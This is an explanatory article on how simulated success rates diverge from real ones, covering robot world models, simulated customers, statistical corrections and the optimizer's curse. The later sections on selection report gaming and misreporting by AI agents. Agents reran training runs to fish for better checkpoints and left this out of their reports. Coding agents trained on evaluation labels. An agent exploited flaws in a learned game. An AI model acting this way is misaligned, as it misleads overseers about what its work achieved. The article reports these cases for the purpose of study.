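### If the early dates prove right

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast probability was right, and even weaker evidence about the equations that produced it. Suppose superhuman coders do arrive by the end of 2027. The original simulation, with its bug, gave that about a 55% chance, and the corrected version about 30%. The December 2025 model gave a 9% chance of their arrival before August 2027. Judged by that outcome alone, each improvement would seem to have made the simulation less accurate. The outcome would also fit a curve without shrinking doubling times. One of titotal's six curves assumed steady growth at the recent pace and reached Jurkovic's standard for a superhuman coder in mid-2027.

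Measurements along the way are a better test of the curve, but they are inconclusive so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These are horizons at 50% success, and the newer tasks are harder, so the comparison is rough. Before any speed-up from AI research, the original middle settings imply 22-fold growth over those 20 months if the doubling time stays constant and 48-fold growth if it shrinks. The observed 27-fold growth is closer to the first. But METR also found that horizons were now doubling every 3.6 months, faster than the 4.5 months assumed at the start, which is consistent with acceleration.

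The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. titotal argued that a model needs strong theory or a good record against data before anyone bases life decisions on it. The forecasters replied that people have to make such decisions with or without a model. Someone considering law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI will change the profession. Both sides recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The dates had too little support to be treated as measured probabilities, but that is a reason to try other assumptions rather than ignore the model.

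Open code made that possible. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, describes an outsider who found the assumption of shrinking doublings suspicious and set its probability to about zero. Readers can also reweight the three types of growth, as with the kinds of delivery day. If the forecasters had published only a median of August 2027, titotal could have disputed the date but would not have found the bug that shifted the median by nine months.

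## Measuring and correcting the gap between simulation and reality

A delivery company can measure the gap between its simulator and reality by trying its plan on real days and comparing the results with simulations run under the same conditions. We can't check the AI 2027 simulations this way because the years to 2030 happen only once.

In a matched trial, evaluators run the same plan under the same conditions in the simulator and in the real world, and apply the same success criterion to both runs. For the delivery plan, the lorries drive the route on a real day while somebody records the weather, traffic, breakdowns and absences. The simulator then runs the plan under those conditions. Whoever enters the conditions should not know when the lorries arrived, because they might exaggerate how bad conditions were on a day when the lorries were late. Without matching, the gap between simulated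 and real results could be due only to different weather on the two sets of days.

Suppose the company runs 40 matched trials, with these results.

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The plan succeeded on 87.5% of the days in the simulator and on 70% in reality, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. The results disagreed on nine days, and on eight of those the plan worked only in the simulator. A fair coin would split nine tosses at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so the gap is probably not just luck. But its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 31 points.

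The evidence for a gap is the lopsided split in the disagreements, not their number. Suppose a simulator had exactly the right success rate, 87%, and the plan failed purely by chance. The simulated and real results for the same day would then differ with probability 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%, which also comes to nine days in 40. But those nine days would tend to split about evenly between days when only the simulated run succeeded and days when only the real one did.

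### Level, correlation and ranking

Researchers who compare several policies in a simulator and in reality mostly use three measures. The difference in level is the average distance between the simulated and real success rates. Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures the real cost of putting policies in the wrong order. With R for a policy's real success rate, each pair of policies gets a score:

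violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses the order of i and j, otherwise 0

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average of each policy's largest rank violation. If the simulation ranks two policies in the wrong order, the MMRV hardly rises when their real success rates are 60% and 61%, but rises a lot when they are 40% and 70%.

The three measures can disagree, as an example with four delivery plans and two simulators shows.

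| | Real success rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40% | 70% | 41% |
| Plan B | 50% | 75% | 57% |
| Plan C | 60% | 80% | 56% |
| Plan D | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| Average difference in level | | 22.5 points | 3.25 points |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MMRV | | 0 points | 5 points |

Simulator X ranks the plans perfectly but overstates every success rate by 15 to 30 percentage points. Its rate is always 50% plus half the real rate, and this kind of shift and rescaling doesn't affect the correlation between simulated and real rates. Simulator Y's rates are all within seven points of the real ones, but it ranks plans B and C in the wrong order. B and C each have a rank violation of 10 points and the other two plans have none, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 5 points.

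A company that only wants the best of the four plans can use either simulator. If it needs a plan that works on at least 80% of days, Simulator X would lead it to accept plans C and D, which both work on far fewer days. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ widely, because even a crude simulator can rank a policy that nearly always succeeds above one that nearly always fails.

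### Robot policies in generated video

Robotics researchers have begun to use video generators as simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video model Veo to show what a robot's cameras would see after a given series of movements. The robot's control policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, Veo generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge from the video whether the robot completed the task.

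The study tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. It ran each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and in reality. Veo ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they rose roughly in line with the real ones. Veo was therefore useful for choosing between versions but not for predicting how often each would succeed.

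The results were similar when the researchers changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Veo correctly predicted that the toys would harm the strongest policy least and the unfamiliar object would harm it most. Across these changes, the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 6 points, so the predicted order was good but not perfect. The predicted rates were again too low. The policies were harder to rank with unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

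Veo also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way, and a real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. Once a real trial confirms a fault like this, it no longer matters that the simulated success rates were too low.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller difference between simulated and real success rates. The team tested its world model, HF-WM, on six robot policies with 90 matched sessions each, and GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 points on average, or about two sessions in 90. The correlation was 0.983. The MMRV was 0.2 points, all of it because the model predicted a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session.

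But HF-WM's task was easier than Veo's. It received the movements that each policy had made and only had to predict their result. In Veo, a flaw in one image could cause the policy to make a wrong movement, which could lead to further errors. The HF-WM result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict the results of a policy that had to react to its images. The real rates are also uncertain. A rate near 50% in 90 sessions has a margin of error of about 10 points, and even a simulator that reproduces those sessions perfectly does not narrow it.

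### Failed grasps that look like successes

World models for robots learn mainly from recordings of successful work, which contain few dropped objects or missed grasps. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads to generated videos in which an object rises with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. Such a simulator would make a policy that often misses look better than it is.

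To measure the problem, the researchers altered recorded robot movements, which made some grasps miss, and generated videos of 160 altered attempts. Three people inspected each video. After ordinary training, 48% of the videos from the researchers' own world model contained an implausible interaction between robot and object. The researchers then trained a second model on human judgments of faults in generated videos and used its scores to reward the world model for plausible outcomes. The share of videos with an implausible interaction fell to 6%.

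They also checked how such errors affect success rates, using 240 attempts by four policies. The table compares DreamTrue with Ctrl-World, an earlier world model.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average error in groups of ten attempts | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

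DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 attempts wrong, but its overall success rate was almost exactly right because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out. They cancelled out less within the 24 groups of ten attempts, each of which covered one policy on one task in one visual setting. The success rates for these groups were off by an average of 7.1 points, which is still less than one attempt per group.

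The true outcomes in this test came from a physics simulator, not from real robots, so the table compares one kind of simulation with another. DreamTrue's training data also included recordings from the same physics simulator, which may have given it an advantage.

Tu and colleagues found further evidence that world models reproduce failures less accurately than successes. They inferred the robot's movements from generated videos and compared them with the movements it was commanded to make. For OSCAR, the strongest competing model on this measure, the error was 60% larger in failed attempts than in successful ones. For HF-WM, which was trained on altered movements, the error was nearly the same in both.

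Ctrl-World's success rates were too high on average and Veo's were too low. Knowing that a simulator is a video model therefore isn't enough to tell whether its success rates are too high or too low.

### Simulated customers

Many tests of AI agents have to simulate people as well as objects. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent passes if its actions leave the company's database in the right state, although people sometimes disagree with that result.

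In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The gap may arise because people often write very short messages, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, rarely does. In these conversations, 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. One person who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three turns.

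A simulated customer that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. The study included four models specially trained to imitate people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. Telling a general-purpose model to behave more like a person did not close the gap either. On 50 tasks, they asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to that of real customers, but the average gap in success rates, measured within groups of similarly difficult tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points.

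The three separate groups of people who did the 165 tasks also differed from one another, by about 8 points in success rate on the same measure. The closest language model playing the customer was about 10 points from the human groups. Its success rates were therefore almost as close to people's as one group's were to another's, even though it wrote very differently from people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) shows how a small overall gap can hide larger ones. The study used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated conversations to tasks it had completed in all five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points lower, but the gap within each level averaged 15.1 points.

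On the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was zero, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so new simulated conversations would probably have produced some successes too. The selection of tasks can't explain the gap on those with a simulated rate of 60%, where the agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time. The average for all retail tasks was 68%, so chance would more likely have made 60% an underestimate.

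The reasons for failure also differed. Among 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it handle customers who misread or forget something.

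The real success rate depends on who the customers are. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller, and Seshadri and colleagues could not distinguish them from chance. A company would still do best to test an agent with its own customers.

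### One agent with seven simulated customers

The choice of simulated customer can change an agent's score as much as switching to a better agent would. Seshadri and colleagues found a difference of nearly nine points depending on which of two Claude models played the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven different models as the customer, on 375 tasks in telecoms, air travel, retail and banking. The agent's average score ranged from .644 to .796 overall, and from .588 to .886 in retail.

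No people took part, so the study doesn't show which score is closest to the success rate with real customers. It measured how well the simulated customers followed their instructions, and found that they broke them at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. One simulated customer said it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did.

The customer's most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. When this happened, the agent's success rate was only about four points lower on average. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call, because the customer had done part of its work. Readers could not tell from the success rate alone that the task had become easier.

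Customers who strayed from their goal were less common but much more damaging, lowering the agent's success rate by about 52 points. The agent's average score was lowest when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer. That model followed its instructions least reliably of the seven, so the customer probably caused some of the agent's failures. The figures on breaches are less certain than the agent's scores, because one language model both wrote the rules for spotting breaches and applied them.

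### Correcting the rate with matched trials

A company that has measured its simulator gap can use it to correct the simulated success rate. Let Y be 1 if the plan succeeds on a real day and 0 if it fails, and let f be the simulated result for the same day. Then

Y = f + (Y − f)

and the same is true of the averages over all days:

real success rate = average of f + average of (Y − f)

This holds for any simulator, however bad. Estimating the first average takes only simulated runs, which are cheap. Estimating the second takes matched trials, which are expensive, but it doesn't need to use the same days as the first. Prediction-powered inference estimates each average from its own data and adds the two. With N simulated runs and n matched trials,

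corrected rate = (f₁ + … + f_N) / N + [(Y₁ − f₁) + … + (Yₙ − fₙ)] / n

Statisticians developed a method for combining a few careful measurements with many machine predictions, for example in classifying galaxies. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and called their version SureSim.

The delivery plan succeeded in 87% of the 1,000 simulated runs. In the 40 matched trials, it succeeded on 28 real days and 35 simulated ones. The corrected rate is

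0.87 + (28 − 35) / 40 = 0.87 − 0.175 = 69.5%

Its margin of error has two parts. A single simulated result has a variance of 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113. For the matched trials, Y − f is −1 on eight days, 1 on one day and 0 on the other 31. The average of its square is 9/40, or 0.225, and subtracting the square of its own average gives a variance of 0.225 − 0.175² = 0.194. The two sets of data are independent, so the variances of their averages add up:

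standard error = √(0.113 / 1,000 + 0.194 / 40) = 0.0705

The margin is 1.96 times this, or 13.8 points, so the interval runs from about 56% to 83%. It leaves out the reported 87%.

The 40 real results alone give nearly the same answer, a success rate of 70% (28/40) with a margin of error of 14.2 points. Adding 1,000 simulated runs reduced the margin to 13.8 points, about as much as two more real days would have. A million more runs would reduce it only to 13.7 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 matched trials.

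### When simulation adds precision

With plenty of simulated runs, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone if Y − f varies less than Y, which happens when the covariance of Y and f is more than half the variance of f. For the delivery plan, the variance of Y − f is 0.194 and that of Y is 0.210, so the correction adds little precision. As in the comparison of two plans on the same scenarios, pairing helps most when the failures tend to fall on the same days.

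Suppose the plan had succeeded on 35 of the 40 days in the simulator and on 35 in reality, and the results had differed on just two days. The variance of Y − f would be 0.05, compared with 0.109 for the real results. The margin would be about 7 points with the correction and 10 points without it. Matching the 7-point margin without a simulator would take about 80 real trials, so the simulation would have saved the company 40 days of testing. The calculation is rough because it rests on only two differences, but the benefit is clearly larger than before.

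SureSim's experiments cover both situations. A robot arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. The researchers made digital copies of about 120 real objects from photographs. They repeatedly drew 60 matched trials and combined them with simulations of up to 700 or 2,100 other objects. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato. The other, a general-purpose policy called π0, started from either four positions or the three easiest.

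| | Tomato policy | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same trials | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation between trials | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

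The simulator's average score was furthest from reality for the tomato policy, but it saved the most trials there. The correction removes the average error, so the saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which attempts will fail. With π0 in the three easy positions, nearly every real attempt succeeded, which left little variation to predict. The simulated failures did not coincide with the real ones, so subtracting them only added noise.

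The variances for the tomato policy suggest that simulation could replace nearly half of the real trials. In practice it replaced fewer, probably because Badithela and colleagues calculated intervals that are valid for any number of trials and do not assume a bell curve. Such intervals are wider, which is a reasonable tradeoff when there are only 40 or 60 trials.

The correlations in this table compare individual attempts by one policy, while HF-WM's correlation of 0.983 compared the average success rates of six policies. A simulator can rank policies very well and still predict poorly which attempts will fail, in which case it would save few real trials.

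Chance also limits how much a simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed. In the earlier example, the simulator has the right success rate but its failures are purely random, so Y − f has twice the variance of Y, and a correction based on single runs would make the estimate less precise. To reduce this problem, Badithela and colleagues simulated each real attempt from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores. The delivery company could likewise simulate each of its 40 days with many seeds and use the average as f. This would reduce the randomness in the simulated results, but not in the real ones.

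It is also possible to give the simulation less weight. With a weight of λ, the estimate becomes

real average + λ × (simulated average over 1,000 runs − simulated average over the 40 days)

A weight of 1 gives the corrected rate above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance of f. For the delivery plan, this is about 0.57, which would reduce the margin to about 13 points. But the company would have to estimate the weight from the same 40 days, which can make the result look more precise than it is. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method and found that adding simulations could make its intervals miss the true value more often.

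### Which days to test

The correction works only if the matched trials come from the scenario distribution that the company cares about, because the gap may be much larger on some kinds of day than on others.

| | Simulated success rate | Real success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Disrupted | 74% | 40% | 34 points |
| Severe | 26% | 14% | 12 points |

With 70% calm, 25% disrupted and 5% severe days, the average gap is 17.5 points and the real success rate is 69.5%. If the company held all its trials on calm days because they are easier to organise, it would subtract only 12 points and estimate a success rate of 75%. If it tested only on disrupted days, it would estimate 53%.

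Choosing the days at random prevents this, as long as nobody looks at the simulated results first. Badithela and colleagues drew their real trials at random from the full list of scenarios. The alternative is to decide how many days of each kind to test, correct each kind separately, and weight the results by each kind's share of all days. This ensures that rare kinds are included, but the correction for severe days will be very uncertain if only two are tested.

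For tests with simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If that set has a larger share of hard tasks than ordinary business does, its results need reweighting before anyone uses them to correct the simulated results. Results from Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, which are divided equally among difficulty levels, would also need reweighting.

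Running real trials on random days does not correct a wrong scenario mix in the simulator. Suppose the company draws its trials from a year with 50% calm, 35% disrupted and 15% severe days. The average gap is then 19.7 points and the real success rate is 58.1%. Subtracting the gap from 87% gives 67.3%, which is nine points too high because the 87% is still based on the milder mix. The real trials alone would have given a better estimate. Reweighting the 1,000 simulated runs to the new mix lowers their success rate to 77.8%, and subtracting 19.7 points from that gives the correct 58.1%.

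A mismatch of this kind may show up before anyone looks at a real result. The simulated success rate on the matched days should be close to the rate in the main batch, apart from sampling error. In the 40 trials, it was 87.5%, compared with 87% in the main batch, so there was no sign of a mismatch.

In SureSim's experiment with π0 in four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the copies of real objects but 0.772 for the additional objects, which came from a different collection. Applying the correction to those averages lowers the estimate from the real score of 0.825 to about 0.78. If the additional objects are harder to pick up than the ones the robot will handle in use, the lower figure is wrong. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test needs thousands of real objects with matching digital models, and that no such collection exists yet.

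The company may also use its matched trials to improve the simulator, for example by lengthening the unloading time until more of the simulated results agree with the real ones. It then needs new trials to measure the remaining gap, because the simulator now fits the days in the original trials better than it will fit others. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise improving simulated customers with one set of human conversations and testing them with another.

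A measured gap also applies only to the plan it was measured on. Among the four plans in Simulator X, the gap ranged from 15 to 30 points, so a correction measured on plan D would leave the estimate for plan A 15 points too high. The error could be larger for a plan that the assistant picked because of its high simulated score.

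## Plans chosen inside the simulator

An assistant that proposes one plan has usually tried others first. If it kept the plan with the highest simulated success rate, that rate is probably too high, even if every run took place and the scenario mix is right. The winning plan probably benefited from luck in its runs and from mistakes in the simulator.

### The luck of the best plan

Suppose the simulator is perfect, and an assistant drafts 20 delivery plans that would each succeed on 70% of days. It runs each plan 100 times in the simulator. Any one plan has a 16% chance of succeeding in 75 or more runs, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The best plan scores 78% on average, so a manager who relies on that score would overestimate the plan's success rate by about 8 percentage points.

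A bell curve gives a quick approximation:

average best score = true rate + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of plans. It is 0.85 for three plans, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 100 runs the standard error is 4.6 points, so the formula gives 78.6%, close to the exact average of 78.3%. With 1,000 runs per plan, the best of the 20 would score about 72.7%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. In their simplest example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

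The effect is smaller when one option is much better than the rest, because that option is then usually chosen for its actual quality. Smith and Winkler used simulation to calculate how much smaller. In a correction the following year, they reported that an error in their simulation model had made those numbers wrong, though the general conclusion held.

Trying every plan on the same scenarios also helps, as it does when comparing two plans. If the correlation between the plans' results is 0.75, the average excess is half as large as it would be if each plan were tried on separate scenarios.

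Smith and Winkler's own remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to move each score towards what was believed before the test:

corrected rate = usual rate + w × (score − usual rate)

w = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + sampling variance)

Suppose the true rates of similar plans average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 100 runs, w is 25 / (25 + 21), or 0.54, and the correction lowers a winning score of 78% to 74%. The company needs some record of earlier plans to know the average and the spread, and if it gets them badly wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

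### When the search finds a mistake

The effect of luck changes with each new batch of runs, but a mistake in the simulator favours the same plans every time. Suppose the delivery simulator has no data for one loading bay and treats unloading there as instant. A dispatcher who compares three hand-drawn plans may never notice the mistake, but a program that searches thousands of routes will probably find that sending every lorry to that bay raises the success rate, and return this as its best plan.

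The formula for w can include such mistakes. If the simulator's errors also vary between plans with a standard deviation of 5 points, w falls to 25 / (25 + 21 + 25), or 0.35. Running each plan 1,000 times reduces the 21 to about 2, but w rises only to 0.48. Even with unlimited runs, about half of the winner's lead over the usual rate would be simulator error. This estimate is optimistic for a flaw like the loading bay, which affects few plans but changes their results a lot.

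Measurements of coding agents show that a rare flaw can produce the top scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared the scores of 312 runs in which agents built prediction models. Ten runs broke the rules, five of them by training on the labelled file meant for the evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs, and excluding the ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Excluding them hardly changed the median best score in batches of three or ten runs, because most batches that small contain none of them. But a batch of ten drawn at random from the 312 would include one of the top seven about 20% of the time, and a batch of 100 would do so more than 90% of the time.

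### Training in a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) saw an agent exploit a learned simulator. In *World Models*, they trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The network learned from 10,000 games played with random moves. A small control program then learned to play entirely inside the imitation. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

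In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick exists in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imitation more random by raising its temperature. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 games of the real Doom.

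| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better there than chance. The agent that scored highest in the real game had the second-lowest simulated score.

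The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so any agent would have scored well without learning anything. Whether the fireballs vanished, however, depended on how the agent moved.

Extra randomness made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. It also changed what the simulated score meant. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and at 1.30 it was so hard that the agent learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing the agents in the real game, which a planner without access to the real environment could not do.

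### Diplomacy plans that worked only in the model

Other people's actions are harder to simulate than the effects of a fireball. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. In each phase, the players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A program called a rules engine works out the exact result, which researchers can compare with a language model's predictions.

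The study started from 500 board positions. One player was the agent, which succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. All seven players used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, and always took its first choice of orders. In the engine, the agent succeeded 65.0% of the time.

The agent then played from the same positions inside a language model, which predicted each new board. In one condition, the model received only the agent's orders and had to predict the other six players' moves. In the other, it also received the other players' orders, which DipNet generated from the predicted board. Finally, the researchers replayed the agent's orders from these games in the engine. They tested two general-purpose models from OpenAI and two small Qwen3 models they had further trained on Diplomacy records.

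| | Others imagined: in the model | Others imagined: replayed | Others supplied: in the model | Others supplied: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |

GPT-6-Sol's 44-point drop, from 83.6% to 39.8%, combines the simulator's overestimate with the effect of the agent no longer being able to adapt its orders. In the simulator, the agent chose new orders in each phase after seeing the predicted board. In the replay, it had to follow those same orders whatever happened, while its opponents responded to the true board. Any order that was illegal on the true board had no effect.

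The effects can be separated using the 65.0% success rate, which also comes from an agent that chose new orders in each phase. GPT-6-Sol overstated the success rate of that policy by 18.6 points. The other 25.2 points were lost because the replayed orders were written for boards that never arose. Wrong predictions caused this loss too, since a perfect model would have produced the same boards as the engine, and the replay would have succeeded 65.0% of the time. But an agent that could see the true board and change its orders would have avoided the loss. For a delivery company, the first comparison applies if the dispatcher can reroute lorries, and the second applies if drivers follow a printed route.

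The results with supplied moves confirm that a poor replay does not always mean the simulator inflated the success rate. Inside Qwen3-1.7B the agent succeeded 55.8% of the time, less often than in the engine, yet this still fell to 50.8% on replay because small errors had accumulated. In a separate test with every player's orders given, this model placed most pieces correctly after five steps but got the whole board right in only 5.6% of cases. GPT-6-Luna's 18.2% is low partly because the model often produced a board on which the game could not continue, which counted as a failure.

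GPT-6-Luna also did not overstate the agent's chances compared with play in the engine, even when it had to simulate the opponents. The other three models overstated them by about 18 points each. They may have simulated opponents who attacked too little, which would make the agent's supply centres easy to keep. In phases when pieces move and fight, none of the models predicted the next board better than a simple rule that carried out the agent's orders and left the other players' pieces in place.

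Every opponent followed one fixed policy, so the gap may be larger or smaller against people or against programs that learn during play. Changing the agent made little difference. When the agent was a version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning, it succeeded 85.2% of the time inside Qwen3-1.7B, 46.4% in the replay and 67.4% in the engine.

### More candidates, no more success

The optimizer's curse cannot explain those results, because the agent followed DipNet's first choice instead of picking the best of several plans. Ni and colleagues tested selection in a separate experiment. Before each movement phase, the agent drew up several sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each one, and the agent carried out the set with the best predicted position. The agent played in the engine and saw the true board every time, so losing the chance to replan can't have affected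 the outcome.

When the model was given the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more supply centres as the number of candidates rose. With ten candidates, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 board changes chose almost as well as the engine. When the same model had to predict the opponents' orders, adding candidates, up to 32, kept raising the predicted gain of the chosen orders but barely increased the actual gain.

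More runs would not have helped here, because the model always gave its most likely prediction and would have repeated the error. Another of the study's tests suggests where the error came from. The researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. A Qwen3-1.7B trained on less data still predicted a difference 51.5% of the time without the opponents' orders, compared with 33.1% with them. The model may have been filling in different opposing orders for each candidate. If so, the highest-scoring orders would often be the ones that happened to be paired with the weakest opposition.

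A simulator with this fault can still be useful for training. The larger-data Qwen3-1.7B labeled 72.5% of its imagined games as successes, against 62.9% for games played in the engine from the same starting positions. Ni and colleagues trained new policies on successful games of both kinds. A policy trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of 200 tests. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, and adding 1,000 real ones raised it to 54.0%, so the policy learned reasonable moves from the imagined games even though their success rate was too high.

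### Reporting the best of many runs

An assistant can also get an inflated score from a single plan by running it repeatedly and reporting the best result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that did this in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

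According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, when progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention them.

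On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after excluding the gain from reruns and accounting for the method's slower training, so selection explains only part of the drop. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Each reported score came from an actual run, so a check of the logs would have found it.

Selection can also happen one step at a time, when an agent keeps a change that seems to work and builds on it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model or improve a chip design. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16% in the first task and 29% in the second had beaten the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements, respectively. Agents may misread results for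 reasons other than luck, but a delivery plan that an assistant revised 50 times this way could contain many changes that never helped.

### Remedies and their limits

Luck is easier to remove than the simulator's mistakes. Once the assistant has chosen a plan, it can run that plan on fresh scenarios and report only the new result. In the example of 20 equal plans, the winner's average then falls from 78% back to 70%. This works only if the fresh result is final, because if the assistant drops the plan after a poor result and tests the runner-up on the same scenarios, those scenarios become part of the selection. Keeping them where the planning agent can't read them is also safer, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* recommends for evaluation data. However, fresh scenarios do not expose the simulator's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent would also have scored about 2,086 in new simulated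 games.

A second simulator can expose some plans that succeed only because of errors in the first. A plan that relies on instant unloading in one simulator should do worse in another that has the correct unloading time, even if the second is no more accurate overall. The check loses its value if the planner searches for plans that score well in both. It also fails when the simulators share a mistake. The Diplomacy agent's simulated success rates under GPT-6-Sol and the two Qwen3 models were within a point of one another, and all three were about 18 points too high.

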